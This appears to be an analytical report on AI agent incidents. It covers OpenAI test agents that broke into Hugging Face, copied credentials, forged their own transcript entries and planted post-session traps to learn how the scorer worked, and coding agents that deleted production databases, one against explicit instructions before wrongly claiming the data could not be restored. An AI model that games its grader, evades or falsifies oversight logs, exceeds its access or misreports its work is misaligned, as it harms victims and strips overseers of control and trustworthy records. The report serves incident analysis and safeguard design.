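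On 19 July, responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping the test. In that time, agents copied 956 passwords and keys from OpenAI's own systems, took control of a server and created a new administrator account. The stolen keys included credentials for the security tool that had raised the alarm. OpenAI does not report that the agents used them to interfere with the tool, but a provider should keep such credentials where its agents can't reach them.

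OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying behaviour. If the staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. If this rule had covered the alert on 19 July, the test would have stopped by about 13:00, more than an hour and a half before the agents copied the keys. The rule also makes pausing the default in cases of doubt, whereas on 27 June the staff let the test continue without having ruled out a real problem.

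OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made this assessment, and it gives no false-alarm rate. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

Stopping every copy took longer still. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack. Six days later they found another version and shut that down too. A provider needs an up-to-date list of running copies before an emergency, or it won't know whether its stop button has worked.

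### Matching the records of two companies

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attack from the victim's side. A language model sorted the platform's security data, and a combination of signals revealed the intrusion. The agents entered on a Saturday. The disclosure, published on a Thursday, says the company detected them "earlier this week", so detection probably took about two days. Afterwards, the company changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

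Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Safeguards in the commercial models it tried first blocked the attack commands, because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run itself. A provider that plans to analyse its logs with a language model should test in advance whether the model will process them, particularly if the logs contain hostile instructions from CVs.

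A later timeline by Hugging Face, quoted on the link blog skybrian-links, covers about 17,600 of the agent's actions. Investigators recovered them from its logs on a code sandbox, a rented environment for running programs. Much of the evidence therefore came from records the attacker left on another company's system. If that company had deleted them after a day, investigators would have reconstructed much less of the attack.

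On 16 July, Hugging Face knew much of what the attacker had done but not which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the name of OpenAI's server and the same account on the outside service.

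These shared details linked the two sets of records, just as a common case number links the logs of a recruitment company and an employer. But the link existed only by luck, because the agents happened to reuse an account and leave the credentials there.

### What the records revealed about motive

According to OpenAI's report, the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Either motive would lead an agent to search Hugging Face for private data, so a reviewer with only a log of tool calls could hardly tell which motive the agent had.

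The investigators also had the agents' written reasoning, and they used a language model to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scoring and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. When it had to choose a main motive, it chose the scoring for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not check these classifications in detail, and they note that the two motives were often hard to separate.

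The agents' actions support the same conclusion. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to calculate the secret codes, so they had little need for stolen answers. But they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any code they had obtained in an unintended way. Some therefore set traps that would send information about the scorer to the message board after their own session had ended. This evidence is more convincing than the classification because it does not depend on whether the written reasoning was accurate. (OpenAI's scorer did not actually read the transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes.)

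The case is also relevant to how long a provider should keep a model's reasoning. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack nine days after they first extracted data from Hugging Face. If it had deleted the reasoning after a week, much of the evidence would have been gone before anyone knew it mattered. A short retention period is still sensible for text full of applicants' data, but it should be longer than the provider normally needs to detect a problem.

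### Missing and falsified entries

The investigators had a great deal of data, but the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times for each session. Wijk and colleagues had to estimate when individual actions took place, and they checked their method against exact times for 20 tool calls. They would not have needed to estimate if every entry had a timestamp, as in Sharif's log format.

Some transcripts also ended early, and recent activity could vanish from a transcript when software reset the agent's environment. The investigators believe they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI's rebuilt server started without the earlier message board. The company had preserved the old server's storage, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before the rebuild.

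Some transcript entries were false because the agents had found a way to replace part of the software that executed their tool calls, so the transcript showed one command while another ran. At least 96 transcripts contain such forgeries. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The forgeries the investigators found were all small and obvious experiments, but the investigators could not rule out others that were harder to detect.

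OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the forged output in the investigators' transcripts, unless the graders and monitors use a separate record. In either case, the forgeries show why a gateway outside the agent's environment should record the agent's actions.

The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read so much material. It made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was assessing. For example, it failed to point out that an agent had deliberately given a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had misled them. They also say they could not have done the work in the available time without AI, so an independent model would have been better than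 none.

OpenAI set the dates for the investigation, agreed the questions with the investigators and could redact non-public information. It did not pay the investigators but gave them computing credits, of which they used about $400,000. OpenAI's safeguards and response were outside the agreed scope, so OpenAI is the only source for the account of the early alerts.

### How the case reached the Commission

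According to Bastians and Herbosch in Lawfare, OpenAI disclosed the incident to the Commission's AI Office as well as to the public. They consider this incident reportable under Article 55, though not necessarily later ones. Hennis (2026) doubts in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Act required even this report. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers such incidents at all.

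Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents used a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to customers. Because of the exemption for testing before release, GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement makes it easier to argue that the reporting duty applied. The argument would be weaker if an unreleased model did the same thing alone, even though the harm to the victim would be the same.

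It is also debatable whether the harm was serious enough. Article 3(49) mentions serious harm to property, and stolen credentials and copied datasets do not obviously meet that test. The Code of Practice lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately, but it is voluntary. In *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, Euractiv reports that OpenAI did not formally report another incident, known as "RubyGems". The AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be.

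The AI Office could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026, after the break-in. It sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic because it judged that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. The Anthropic case concerned a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

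Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked further questions, including how many incidents there had been, which places in the EU were affected, how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. A company can answer the first two questions quickly only if its incident records show whom each incident affected and in which country. Tool-call logs seldom contain that information, so someone has to add it during the investigation.

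### Two deleted databases

In April 2026, Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, described on X how a coding agent had deleted the company's database. The agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor, encountered a credential problem in a test environment and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. It used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions. One call removed the production database and the backups stored with it, which Crane said took nine seconds. Railway later recovered the data.

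In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the software company Replit. He had told the agent to make no changes without permission, but it deleted a production database with records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from production ones.

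When the customers asked for an explanation, both agents listed instructions they had broken. These "confessions" attracted a lot of attention, but they are poor evidence of the cause because a model writes them afterwards, in response to an accusation. Replit's agent was also wrong about whether the data could be restored, which was easy to check. For PocketOS, a more useful log would record which file the token came from, what the token permitted and which call used it.

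The table shows when different controls could have acted.

| Control | PocketOS | Replit | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions limited to the task | The domain token cannot delete storage | The agent's account cannot delete production data | Before the deletion |
| Hard rule that holds destructive calls for approval | Holds the call to Railway | Holds the database command | Before the deletion |
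| Path policy against using credentials from unrelated files | Blocks the token | Does not apply | Before the deletion |
| Separate test and production systems | Helps only if the token cannot reach production | The agent damages only test data | Before the deletion |
| Delayed deletion | Leaves time to cancel | Leaves time to cancel | After the call, before permanent loss |
| Alert to a person, or a stop button | Too late to prevent the deletion | Probably too late | After the deletion |
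| Backup in another place | Restores the data | Restores the data | After the deletion |

No alert threshold would have brought a person to the screen within nine seconds. A statistical detector that counts calls would probably not have raised an alert either, because a single call did the damage. The same limits apply to the recruitment agent if its account can delete the table of applications. The employer should remove that permission, since the agent does not need it.

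Lemkin's instruction to change nothing was text in the model's input, and no software enforced it. A provider should therefore not list a system prompt instruction as a safeguard against irreversible harm. Such an instruction may make a deletion less likely, but only a control outside the model can block the call.

### Why these cases are a poor sample

Three cases are weak evidence of how often alerts work, especially since these became known because something went badly wrong. If a hard rule stops a deletion, the customer has no reason to write about it on X. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically. Such records could show how many dangerous actions controls stopped and how many they missed, if companies included the failed attempts.

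Most of the accounts also come from people with an interest in how the incidents are described. OpenAI had reason to stress its improvements, Hugging Face had reason to stress its quick analysis, and the two customers were angry with their suppliers. The accounts of the break-in are more reliable where the companies' records match, as with the stolen credentials, than where only one company could know what happened.

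These incidents differ from high-risk uses most in the kind of harm. Someone eventually notices a stolen credential or an empty database, but a biased ranking shows only in totals across many cases. Faster alerts like those OpenAI and Hugging Face introduced would not reveal it.
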